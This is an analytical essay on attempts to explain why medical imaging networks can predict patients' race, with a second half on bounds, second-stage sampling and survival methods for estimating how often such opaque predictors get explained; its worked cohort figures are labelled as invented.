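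The networks had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they were trained on and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other two collections. The abstract gives 0.91 to 0.99 for outside data, but the 0.99 comes from a network trained and tested on Emory patients. Networks trained on chest CT scans scored 0.87 and 0.90 on outside data. Radiologists generally believe they cannot identify race from medical images.

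### Explanations that fell short

Gichoya's team then tested possible explanations. For several, they measured how well the suspected factor predicted race without the image. The last column below uses the formula for the recovered share.

| Factor | Images | AUC of the factor alone | AUC of the network | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Stanford chest X-rays | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
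| Disease labels | Stanford chest X-rays | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Disease labels | Boston chest X-rays | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Emory chest X-rays | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

A low score for a factor on its own shows that it is not sufficient. Testing whether the network needs the factor requires holding it constant or removing it. The networks' AUC was still 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar body mass index, and about 0.94 among patients with no recorded disease. Black people have denser bones on average, so the team also cut off the brightest part of each X-ray, where bone appears. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95, though the researchers acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

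One result fits this pattern less well. A network the team trained on Boston images with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. The team doesn't discuss this fall in the article's results section, but a smaller training set could explain it if they had to discard many images to equalise the diseases.

The team also altered the images. One filter removed fine detail, and the AUC dropped sharply only when the images were severely blurred. Another removed the broad shapes and left fine texture, and the networks still predicted race from images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Covering the areas that heat maps marked as important lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. Networks did better on the parts of the image outside the lungs than on the lungs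 alone, and best on the whole image.

These tests rule out a cue confined to one place, such as a marker in the corner of the film. They can't show whether the cue comes from the body or the equipment, because a difference in tissue and a difference in exposure or image processing would both spread across the whole picture.

To test whether equipment explained the predictions, the team trained networks on images from a single type of machine and from a single hospital location, and reported that they still predicted race well. The networks also worked at other hospitals, and the team took this as a sign that the networks don't rely on local differences in how staff take images. But if all three hospitals took more bedside X-rays of one group than of another, a network could learn to recognize bedside X-rays and use that to predict race at all of them.

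Gichoya and colleagues concluded that they could not isolate any feature that explained the prediction, so they published a long list of failed explanations, which is rare. But as with Dieck's rejected idea about the X chromosome, the failures appeared in a paper that also reported a success, in this case the prediction itself.

### An earlier score of 0.66

*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), by Jabbour and colleagues, had reported a much weaker result. The team tried to distinguish Black patients from others using X-rays of people with acute respiratory failure. According to Gichoya and colleagues, the study had 1,296 patients and an AUC of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). Even the top of that range is far below 0.91, so chance in a small sample is unlikely to explain the difference.

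Gichoya's team pointed to the training method. Jabbour's group had first trained its network on the Boston and Stanford images, then adjusted only the final layers on its own patients. Gichoya's team suggested that labels in the two stages might not match, but could not check this without access to Jabbour's data.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) supports a simpler version of this explanation. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect diseases on Boston X-rays, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.64, close to Jabbour's 0.66, and both may measure how much information about race remains in a network built for another purpose. A network trained to predict race can learn any cue that helps. A coder who treated 0.66 as a failed replication of 0.97 would therefore be comparing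 two different tasks.

### Counting grey pixels

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) asked whether the signal could lie in brightness alone. They replaced each of 298,827 chest X-rays, from three American academic centres and the Boston collection, with a list of the percentage of pixels at each of 255 shades of grey, so no shapes remained. A model built from decision trees used these lists to separate Black patients from all others, with a reported AUC of 0.77.

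That figure probably overstates how much brightness reveals about race. The highest AUC in any single source was 0.74, and the AUC in the Boston images was about 0.60 to 0.62. Pooling the sources can let a model use an image's source as a clue to race, since about 18% of the Boston images came from Black patients, compared with about 40% of the others. A model that could detect only whether an image came from Boston would have an AUC of about 0.63.

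The 0.77 may also be a misplaced number. On the same task and pooled data, a neural network had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.684, while the decision trees are listed with an accuracy of 68.5% and an AUC of 0.772. That accuracy is lower than the roughly 75% that would come from answering "not Black" every time. If the trees' two figures were swapped, their AUC was about 0.69, close to the 0.70 they scored when separating Black patients from White ones. This is an inference from the pattern of the numbers, though, and the abstract also gives 0.77 as the AUC.

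The fairest comparison uses images from a single scanner model, on which the group ran both methods. Networks given the whole image had an AUC of 0.99, and networks given only the pixel counts had 0.65 to 0.67, about a third as far above the chance level of 0.5. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear whether the 2022 networks used this information. They also note that the counts still reflect body build, since a larger body changes the proportions of light and dark.

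### Settings of the machine

X-ray operators choose the voltage, the exposure and the patient's position. In 2024, Lotter published a paper in *Nature Communications* on how such settings influence the recognition of race from chest X-rays. According to Sutariya and Petersen, the paper found that technical settings, such as the positioning of the view, are major contributors to the networks' ability to recognize race. For this reason, Sutariya and Petersen left side views out of their own study.

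Lotter's finding is compatible with some of what Gichoya's team wrote, because settings can contribute without being the whole explanation, and many hospitals may share the same imaging habits. But it conflicts with the broader claim in the 2022 abstract that the detection is not due to "proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". The team also reasoned that staff in Boston and Stanford had imaged all patients by the same process, "presumably independently of race". If positioning helps a network to predict race, that presumption needs checking.

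The team had already narrowed one claim before journal publication. The preprint, *Reading Race* (2021), suggested that the networks did not rely on "hospital process variables" or on local differences in imaging. The corresponding sentence in the journal version mentions only the local differences.

Burns's group found evidence that two of the settings, voltage and exposure, do not play a leading role. On images from one scanner model, its networks had an AUC of 0.99 whether or not the researchers held those settings within fixed limits. The group used only front views and did not control for position, so its result doesn't contradict Lotter's.

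A network may also have several interchangeable cues. Suppose the tissue, the patient's position and the processing of the image each carry enough information for an AUC of 0.90. Removing any one would barely lower the AUC, so researchers who tested them one at a time would wrongly dismiss all three.

### Age and sex as stand-ins

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, proposed that networks may predict race by detecting age, sex or illness. They used ultrasound videos of the heart from Stanford and from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. A network trained at Stanford had an AUC of 0.85 for sex at Cedars-Sinai but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race.

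The researchers then varied the mix of patients in the training data. When age or sex was balanced between White and other patients, the AUC for race was close to chance. When nearly all the White patients were men and nearly all the others women, it approached 0.84, the AUC for predicting sex. A similar skew in age brought it to about 0.85. So a network can use age or sex as a stand-in for race, but Duffy and colleagues caution that they can't extend the finding to other kinds of images.

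In a 2023 conference abstract, *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues tried a related test on chest X-rays. They kept the training data fixed and varied the sex or age mix of the test set. The AUC for race fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 at the most extreme sex skew and to 0.85 at the most extreme age skew. They concluded that models may predict race primarily through other features, such as sex and age.

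The results support a weaker conclusion than the abstract's. Age and sex affect the prediction, but a network that relied mainly on them should have lost far more performance when the researchers changed how age and sex were related to race. The 2022 team had also found that age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. A coder who copied the abstract's conclusion would enter "Yes, a known feature", which the experiment doesn't justify.

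### Locating a signal and naming its cause

Researchers can locate a signal by showing which part of the data a network needs, such as a region, a range of detail or the overall brightness, without identifying what produces the difference there. A study of heart scans is an example.

In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) used magnetic resonance images of 218 Black and 218 White participants in UK Biobank. The participants were matched for age and sex, and all were scanned with the same scanner model at one site. A network told the two groups apart with 95.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart, accuracy fell to 55.4%. When they blurred the heart and kept the rest, accuracy was 91.3%.

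The signal is mostly outside the heart. The strongest area on the heat maps was on imaging artefacts in 50% of the test images, in another part of the body in 42%, and in the heart in 6%. The artefacts include faint echoes of the skin and fat that appear when the magnetic field interacts with the body. The researchers mention fat under the skin as one place where the groups differ.

Several causes would fit that location, including a difference in the amount or distribution of fat, a difference in the echoes, or both, since fat produces some of the echoes. Black participants had a higher average body mass index, 28.6 against 26.9. Given the reported spread, that gap is about 0.35 standard deviations, so body mass index alone would predict race with only about 57% accuracy, far below the network's score. Measuring the fat layer directly and using a simple model to predict race from it would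 be a better test.

Sutariya and Petersen blacked out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them, or cropped each X-ray to a box containing the lungs, before training their disease networks. On outside data from Stanford, the AUC for race fell from 0.62 to 0.57 with blacking out and to 0.59 with cropping. On the Boston test set, neither step made a clear difference. Some of the information that carried over to Stanford probably came from outside the lungs, as the 2022 results would suggest, but the experiment did not identify it. Adjusting the contrast had no notable effect.

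Pixel counts are harder to classify. People can describe and measure them, so they meet two of the three requirements for a named signal, but nobody has shown that they account for the predictions of networks given the full image. They also don't identify what in the patient or the machine makes them differ between groups. So they are better recorded as a location, though one in brightness and not in space.

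The distinction between locating a signal and explaining it matters when someone combines studies. Three teams could each locate a signal, one in texture, one in brightness and one outside the lungs. A reader might count three partial explanations, though all three findings could have the same unknown cause.

### Codes with a date

Heart scans, heart ultrasound and chest X-rays are separate tasks and need separate entries. For chest X-rays, the performance holds on new data. The code for the signal should be "No, despite a search", with a date, because such codes can go out of date. Glocker, Jones and colleagues wrote in February 2023, in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, that the mechanism was yet to be uncovered. Anyone who copied that sentence into a tally in 2026 would have missed the pixel counts and Lotter's work on settings.

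The entry also needs a list of attempts with some measure of their strength:

| Year | Candidate on chest X-rays | Strongest evidence | Shared authors with the 2022 team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Body build, disease, bone, age and others | Simple models, plus tests with factors removed or held constant | Same team |
| 2023 | Brightness | Simple model with about a third of the performance | Five |
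| 2023 | Age and sex | Skewed test sets, moderate effect | None |
| 2024 | Machine settings | Reported as major contributors | None |

A lenient coder could enter "Partly as of March 2026" because settings and brightness seem to play some role. A stricter coder would object that no simple model built on named features has come close to the network's score on the same images. Because the attempts are listed, a reader who prefers the other code can change it.

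The number of attempts matters because each failure makes it less likely that there is a signal people can name. As an invented example, suppose that people could name the signal of 60% of opaque predictors, and that each serious attempt would find such a signal 30% of the time when one exists. After four independent failures, the chance that a predictor has a nameable signal falls to 26%. For a predictor on which nobody has published again, it is still 60%. If two of the four attempts came from overlapping teams with the same ideas and count as one, the chance is 34%.

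The 2022 paper also contains candidates for the code "Not followed up". Its networks predicted race from X-rays of the hand, with an AUC of 0.87 or 0.91 depending on the table, and from side views of the neck. A coder would have to search for follow-ups of each result separately, because the work on chest X-rays may not cover them.

The date also makes cases comparable. The chest X-ray predictor had been in print for less than four years in March 2026, so it would be unfair to compare it with one that researchers had ten years to explain. Statistical methods for delayed outcomes can adjust for the difference if each entry has a start date and the date of the last check.

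### Did the stakes draw the follow-up?

Even researchers with no interest in how the predictor worked had good reason to care about it, because a network that detects disease could pick up race as a by-product and make worse errors for some groups. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that the ability to predict race is not itself the important issue, and that the danger lies in using such models in medicine. In an interview with Medical Xpress (2022), Gichoya said researchers needed to understand these "hidden signals" so that later applications would not harm underserved patients.

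All of the follow-up studies described here make a connection to bias in medical AI. That doesn't prove that researchers did them because of their practical importance, since someone who was mainly curious would also mention a serious practical reason. The retinal case shows that curiosity can be enough, because many groups worked on sex prediction although the answer had little practical importance.

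The stakes seem to have affected which questions people asked. Glocker's team, using the same patients as the 2022 study, examined whether disease networks use race rather than what the signal is. They explain that a second model may be able to predict race from a network's internal numbers even if the network's final layer ignores that information. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, altered training images to make race harder to detect. Five of the six had worked on the 2022 paper. Sutariya and Petersen looked for a simple way to reduce the racial information in a disease network, and found that cropping did so on outside data with almost no loss in diagnostic performance.

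None of those three projects required knowing the cause. If cropping images makes a network fairer, a hospital can crop them without anyone learning what information the network was using at the edges. A high-stakes predictor can therefore accumulate many follow-ups while few people search for its signal, and a coder who counted all of them as failed explanations would overstate how hard the signal is to find.

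## Estimating the base rate when most outcomes are missing

The sex and race predictors drew many follow-ups, but most predictors in a random sample will probably have none. Suppose a team draws 200 opaque predictors at random from a sampling frame and searches for later work on each. Researchers have followed up 60 of them, with the results below. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the cohort contains no partial explanations.

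| Outcome | Predictors | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | 24 | 40% |
| Artifact | 15 | 25% |
| Failed to replicate | 9 | 15% |
| Held up but unexplained | 12 | 20% |
| No follow-up | 140 | – |

Researchers have explained 24 of the 60 predictors with known outcomes, a naive share of 40%. Excluding artifacts and failures leaves 36 sound predictors and raises the share to 67%. Both figures describe the whole cohort only if the other 140 predictors would have turned out like these 60.

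### Worst-case bounds

Without that assumption, the explained share must lie between two worst-case bounds. If nobody could explain any of the 140 predictors with no known outcome, the share would be 24 of 200, or 12%. If a proper investigation would explain all of them, it would be 164 of 200, or 82%. The gap of 70 percentage points equals the share of predictors with no known outcome.

The same reasoning gives 7.5% to 77.5% for artifacts, 4.5% to 74.5% for failures and 6% to 76% for predictors that hold up unexplained. The explained share among sound predictors could be anywhere from 14% to 93%.

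*Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) reports that statisticians have used such bounds since at least 1950 and that the economist Charles Manski made them popular in his field. Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain that bounds are appealing because they avoid the untestable assumptions about missing answers that a single estimate usually requires when some people don't answer a survey.

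Sampling more predictors would not narrow the range. If the team had drawn 20,000 predictors and researchers had followed up 30% of them with the same mix of results, the bounds would still be 12% and 82%. When Coppock and colleagues made the sample in a simulated experiment 100 times larger, the statistical error shrank but the range caused by missing outcomes did not.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

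Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced a more extreme version of this problem. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so worst-case bounds on the share of people infected were more than 99 percentage points apart. To narrow the bounds, they assumed that untested people were infected at no higher a rate than tested people. This was reasonable because people generally needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test. The assumption lowered the upper bound to 51.7% and left the lower bound at 0.1%.

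The equivalent assumption for the cohort is that predictors without follow-up are no easier to explain than those with it. The upper bound on the explained share then falls from 82% to 40%, or 56 of the 140 predictors. This assumption is plausible if researchers mostly follow up predictors that offer a clear lead. But if they are drawn to famously puzzling ones, the neglected predictors may be easier to explain, and the explained share lies between 40% and 82%. The choice of assumption therefore determines whether the estimate is below or above 40%. Manski and Molinari could support their assumption with the official criteria for getting a test, but nobody publishes criteria for which predictors deserve a follow-up.

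They also allowed for wrong test results, treating every positive as correct but assuming that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. A predictor classed as "held up but unexplained" resembles a negative test, because researchers may have missed a signal that people could name. If they missed one in 10% to 40% of the 12 unexplained cases, the range for the share of predictors with a nameable signal moves from 12–40% to 12.6–48%. But positive results for predictors are doubtful too, since some published explanations rest only on a heat map. If a quarter of the 24 explanations were wrong, the lower bound would fall to 9%, before allowing for missed signals.

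Another approach is to assume that only some of the missing cases differ from the known ones. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness*, develop bounds for this situation, and Coppock and colleagues use a simple version of it. Let *δ* be the share of the 140 that could have any outcome, while the rest resemble the 60. The explained share then lies between 40% − 28*δ* points and 40% + 42*δ* points:

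| *δ* | Lowest explained share | Highest explained share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 37% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 50.5% |
| 0.50 | 26% | 61% |
| 1 | 12% | 82% |

The table shows how much a conclusion depends on the assumption. For example, the claim that people can explain fewer than half of opaque predictors is secure only if *δ* is below about 0.24. But we can't determine *δ* from the published record. To narrow the range without guessing, the team has to find out what happens when somebody investigates the neglected predictors.

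### Sampling the neglected predictors

The team can investigate a random sample of 35 predictors instead of all 140. For each one, it runs the four performance checks (leakage, baseline, retraining and outside data), then spends the same fixed time searching for the signal. Each sampled predictor stands for four of the 140.

| Outcome | Among the 60 | Among the 35 | Scaled up to the 140 | Whole cohort | Share |
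|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 24 | 5 | 20 | 44 | 22% |
| Artifact | 15 | 4 | 16 | 31 | 15.5% |
| Failed to replicate | 9 | 14 | 56 | 65 | 32.5% |
| Held up but unexplained | 12 | 12 | 48 | 60 | 30% |
| Total | 60 | 35 | 140 | 200 | 100% |

The explained share falls from 40% to 22%. Among sound predictors it falls from 67% to 42%, or 44 of 104.

These estimates have a sampling error, because a different 35 would have given different results. For the 22%, the 95% margin is

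1.96 × 0.70 × √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 35) ≈ 0.08

where 0.70 is the share of the cohort without follow-up and 0.14 is the explained share among the 35. The true figure is therefore probably between 14% and 30%. The formula leaves out the finite-population correction, which allows for the 35 being a large part of the 140 and would reduce the margin to about 7 points. If the team wants a figure for the longer list from which it drew the 200, the margin is about 9 points. The 42% is less certain, with a margin of about 15 points.

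Second-stage sampling comes from survey research. Coppock and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1938 and its use for nonresponse to Hansen and Hurwitz in 1946. Hansen and Hurwitz considered surveys that start cheaply by post, then send interviewers to a random sample of the people who did not reply. They also worked out how many people to include at each stage for a given budget.

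A study of HIV treatment in Zambia shows how much a second stage can change an estimate. Clinics in four provinces had lost track of 28,111 of 165,464 patients. Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, chose 2,892 of the lost patients at random, and health workers searched for them using medical records, phone calls and visits. Estimated two-year mortality was 1.9% based on the clinics' own records, and rose to 7.0% when the traced patients were used to represent all the lost ones.

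The health workers could not establish whether about a quarter of the selected patients were alive. When outcomes are missing at the second stage too, the estimate again has worst-case bounds, though narrower ones. Their width is the share missing at the first stage multiplied by the share missing at the second. In Zambia, that is 17% × 25%, or about 4 percentage points, which is large next to the estimate that 7% of all patients had died. If the team studying predictors could not reach a verdict on seven of its 35, including one that it would otherwise have explained, the explained share would lie between 20% and 34%, before accounting for sampling error.

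Unresolved cases may not resemble the resolved ones. *Comparison of Methods to Correct Survival Estimates and Survival Regression Analysis*, which analyses an HIV programme in the Chiradzulu district of Malawi, cites earlier evidence that lost patients who cannot be traced are more likely to have died than those who can. Predictors could follow a similar pattern if teams that refuse to share their data are also the ones whose results would not hold up.

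The method also depends on what Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability, which means that a case would get the same verdict in either round. This assumption can fail if the second round uses different methods or takes place much later. It is a serious weakness for predictors, because several groups may have worked for years on one of the 60, while each of the 35 gets a few months from one team. Suppose the protocol finds only half of the explanations that open-ended work would find. Five of the remaining 12 "unexplained" cases in the sample should then count as explained, which would raise the explained share from 22% to 32% and the share among sound predictors to 62%.

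The team can check for this by also applying the protocol to some of the first 60, using people who don't know the published verdicts. A random sample of 15 would contain about six that researchers had explained. If the people using the protocol could explain only three of those six, the team would have a rough measure of how much the protocol misses.

### Allowing for time

Recent predictors will look unexplained partly because researchers have had less time to work on them. Arshi and colleagues followed a sample of clinical prediction models. Among those that were externally validated, the median time to first validation was three years, and a quarter took six years or more. Explaining a model probably takes longer than validating it.

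The Kaplan-Meier method censors cases that are still open, so it counts a predictor published four years ago for those four years only. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, explain the complication of competing risks, which are events that prevent the event of interest from happening. For example, a patient who dies of cancer cannot later die of heart disease. Similarly, a predictor that turns out to rely on duplicated patients will never have its signal explained.

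The published verdicts on the 200 predictors can show how the calculation works. The 12 that held up unexplained stay open, because somebody may still explain them. Suppose the other verdicts arrived as follows:

| Years since publication | Open at the start | Explained | Artifact or failure | Too recent to follow further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 200 | 12 | 12 | 76 |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | 12 | 12 | – |

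The chance of an explanation in the first three years is 12 in 200, or 6%. After three years, 176 of the 200 are still open, or 88%. Among the 100 whose later years the team can observe, the chance of an explanation in years four to six is 12%. The chance that somebody explains a predictor within six years is therefore

6% + 88% × 12% = 16.6%

Dividing 24 by 200 gives only 12% because it counts the 76 recent predictors as if they had already gone six years without an explanation.

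The opposite mistake is to treat artifacts and failures as open cases that might still be explained, which happens if the team applies the Kaplan-Meier method to explanations alone and censors everything else. The result here is 1 − 0.94 × 0.88, or 17.3%. The error is small because few of the predictors have any verdict. It can be larger. Among patients admitted to hospital with heart failure, Austin and colleagues estimated the five-year risk of cardiovascular death at 43.0% when they ignored other deaths and at 36.8% when they accounted for them.

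Both methods assume that recent predictors will fare as older ones did from the same age. That may be wrong if methods for explaining models improve, or if researchers lose interest in a topic. Arshi and colleagues found that models published before and after 2010 had roughly similar chances of being validated, but the chances of being explained may have changed.

The 16.6% also measures something different from the 22% in the second-stage estimate. It is the chance that somebody publishes an explanation within six years, so it depends on how many people try. The 22% estimates the share of predictors that people can explain when they try, at least by the protocol or in the published work.

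Explanations can also be overturned. Manski and Molinari's study of infections used the fact that the number of people ever infected can only rise, but the number of explained predictors can fall when a later test shows that a named signal was wrong. A coder who records the date of each verdict can recalculate the figure when this happens.

### Weighting by the chance of follow-up

If the team cannot afford a second stage, it can try to correct the 60 by weighting. Each followed-up predictor represents itself and similar predictors that nobody followed up, so its weight is 1 divided by the chance of follow-up. A natural way to define "similar" is whether the makers shared their model, since usable models got more external validation in Arshi and colleagues' sample. Suppose the cohort divides like this:

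| | Predictors | Followed up | Explained | Weight | Weighted number explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model shared | 80 | 48 | 20 | 1.67 | 33 |
| Model not shared | 120 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 24 | | 73 |

The weighted explained share is 73 of 200, or about 37%, slightly below the naive 40%. The large weights also make the result unstable, since one more or one fewer explanation among the unshared models would change the estimate by 5 points.

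The bigger problem is that the second-stage sample gave 22%. If the weighting were right, about 35% of the neglected predictors, or about 12 of the 35, would have an explanation that people could find. The team found five, and chance would rarely produce a shortfall that large.

Weighting works only if, among predictors with the same recorded traits, the chance of follow-up is unrelated to the outcome. This cohort doesn't meet that condition. By the second-stage estimate, people can explain 44 of the 200 predictors, and researchers had already followed up 24 of those (55%) but only 36 of the other 156 (23%). Researchers may have been able to tell which predictors offered a good lead, but the team had no record of that. The correct weights would have been 1.83 for explained predictors and 4.33 for the rest, and nobody could have known them without the second stage.

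The second stage also uses weights, with each of the 35 counting four times. The team set the one-in-four chance itself, so these weights don't require guessing why researchers chose some predictors.

People who rely on the weaker assumption often don't state it. An appendix to *REFORMS*, a set of consensus recommendations for science that uses machine learning, cites a review of 541 longitudinal studies in developmental psychology. Only 99 of them (18%) discussed whether participants had dropped out at random or for reasons that could bias the results.

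### What a real study would need

Running this design on actual predictors would take five things:

- A fixed frame, chosen before the team looks up any outcomes. If the team cannot be sure how far its money will go, it can rank the neglected predictors in random order and work through them in small batches. Holmes's team did this with blocks of 25 patients. The finished batches are then a random sample wherever the work stops.
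- Coding rules registered before the work starts. These have to spell out terms that sound obvious. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, point out that "validation" has no settled definition and that researchers often describe two random parts of one dataset as independent. They add that nobody can prove a model valid for all places and times. A rule could therefore require a minimum number of cases from a different hospital, and a confidence interval for the AUC that excludes 0.5.
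- Access to models and data. Promises to share on request are not enough. *REFORMS* cites a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had made this promise, of which 1,669 (93%) did not deliver. At that rate, 35 requests would produce data for two or three predictors. The team could retrain models on public collections, but a new network may rely on a different cue from the original. The record should then say that the verdict concerns the task and not the original model.
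- A set budget of effort for each case, such as two weeks for checking performance and ten for finding the signal. Without a limit, the team would probably spend longest on the predictors it found most interesting.
- Publication whatever the result, including the searches that found nothing.

Existing standards cover parts of this list. *REFORMS* includes recommendations on the population a claim is about, the sampling frame, missing data, baselines, leakage, uncertainty and whether results apply elsewhere. Collins and colleagues quote the instruction in TRIPOD, a 2015 reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, that researchers should specify the type of model, how they built it and how they tested it internally. Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 update that extends the guideline to machine learning, researchers should also report whether they had a protocol, whether they registered the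 study, and whether their data and code are available.

These standards would make predictors easier to code, because more papers would describe their data and tests. But they are mainly meant to improve reports of studies that somebody has decided to publish. A paper can meet a reporting guideline by stating that its data are unavailable. The guidelines also do not require anyone to publish a failed search for a model's signal.

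Researchers also don't always follow reporting guidelines. *REFORMS* cites a review of 152 articles, published in 2018 and 2019, on machine-learning models for diagnosis or prognosis. Of these, 98% described their data source as TRIPOD recommends, but only 29% reported how they had handled missing data. In 86 articles, the researchers recommended using the model in clinical practice, and 74 of those 86 contained no external validation.

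Registered reports deal with publication more directly. Under their two-stage review, the journal agrees to publish a study before the researchers have results, provided they carry out the plan properly. If the cohort study were a registered report, the journal could not reject it for explaining only five of 35 predictors, and the team could not change its cutoff for "explained" after seeing the scores without anyone noticing.

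A search for an unknown signal is hard to plan in full, because researchers get ideas by looking at the data. They could plan to explore one part of the data freely and run a fixed test on another part, much as Delavari and colleagues did with retinal photographs.

A registered report also covers only the study that somebody submits, so it would leave out other teams that had tried to explain the same predictors and given up. Funders could help by requiring researchers to register every attempt to explain a model before they begin. After several years, the register would show what fractions of successful and unsuccessful attempts are published. The ratio of those fractions is needed to correct the published success rate.

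### Objections to the design

The most obvious difficulty is the time required. Twelve weeks on each of 35 predictors is 420 weeks. The team can reduce this by checking performance first and stopping when a predictor fails. With 14 failures, it would spend 70 weeks on the checks and 210 on searches for the other 21. That is 280 weeks in total, or nearly six years for one person.

A smaller sample would also be useful if the team finished every case. With 20 predictors and a verdict on each, the interval for the explained share would be about 22 points wide. With 35 predictors and no verdict on 14 of them, the worst-case bounds would be 28 points apart before any sampling error. Another year spent studying the 60 predictors that already have a follow-up would leave the original 70-point gap unchanged.

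A fixed budget may also be unfair to some fields. Ten weeks could be plenty to explain a predictor that uses retinal photographs but far too little for one that uses gene activity. The study would then label predictors in difficult fields "unexplained" when they only needed more time. In the Zambian study, health workers made at least three attempts to find each selected patient, yet the share whose fate they established ranged from 54% to 93% across sites.

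The team could record how many weeks each explanation took to find and analyse effort in the same way as time since publication. A predictor still unexplained after ten weeks would be recorded as unexplained at ten weeks, without assuming that twenty weeks would also have failed. If the five explanations all came in the first four weeks, longer searches would probably add little, at least in the fields where the team succeeded. If three of them came in the last two weeks, the budget was too small. Separate figures for each field would help, but 35 predictors across five fields is only about seven per field, too few for a useful estimate.

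Methods for explaining models also improve, so a result could be out of date by the time it appears. This is a reason to date the figure and keep the models, data and code, so that another team can repeat the search on only the unexplained cases. If new methods later explained four of the 12 unexplained predictors in the sample, those four would represent 16 in the cohort, and the explained share would rise from 22% to 30%. If the second team worked to the same budget, its results would also show whether progress came from better tools or more effort.
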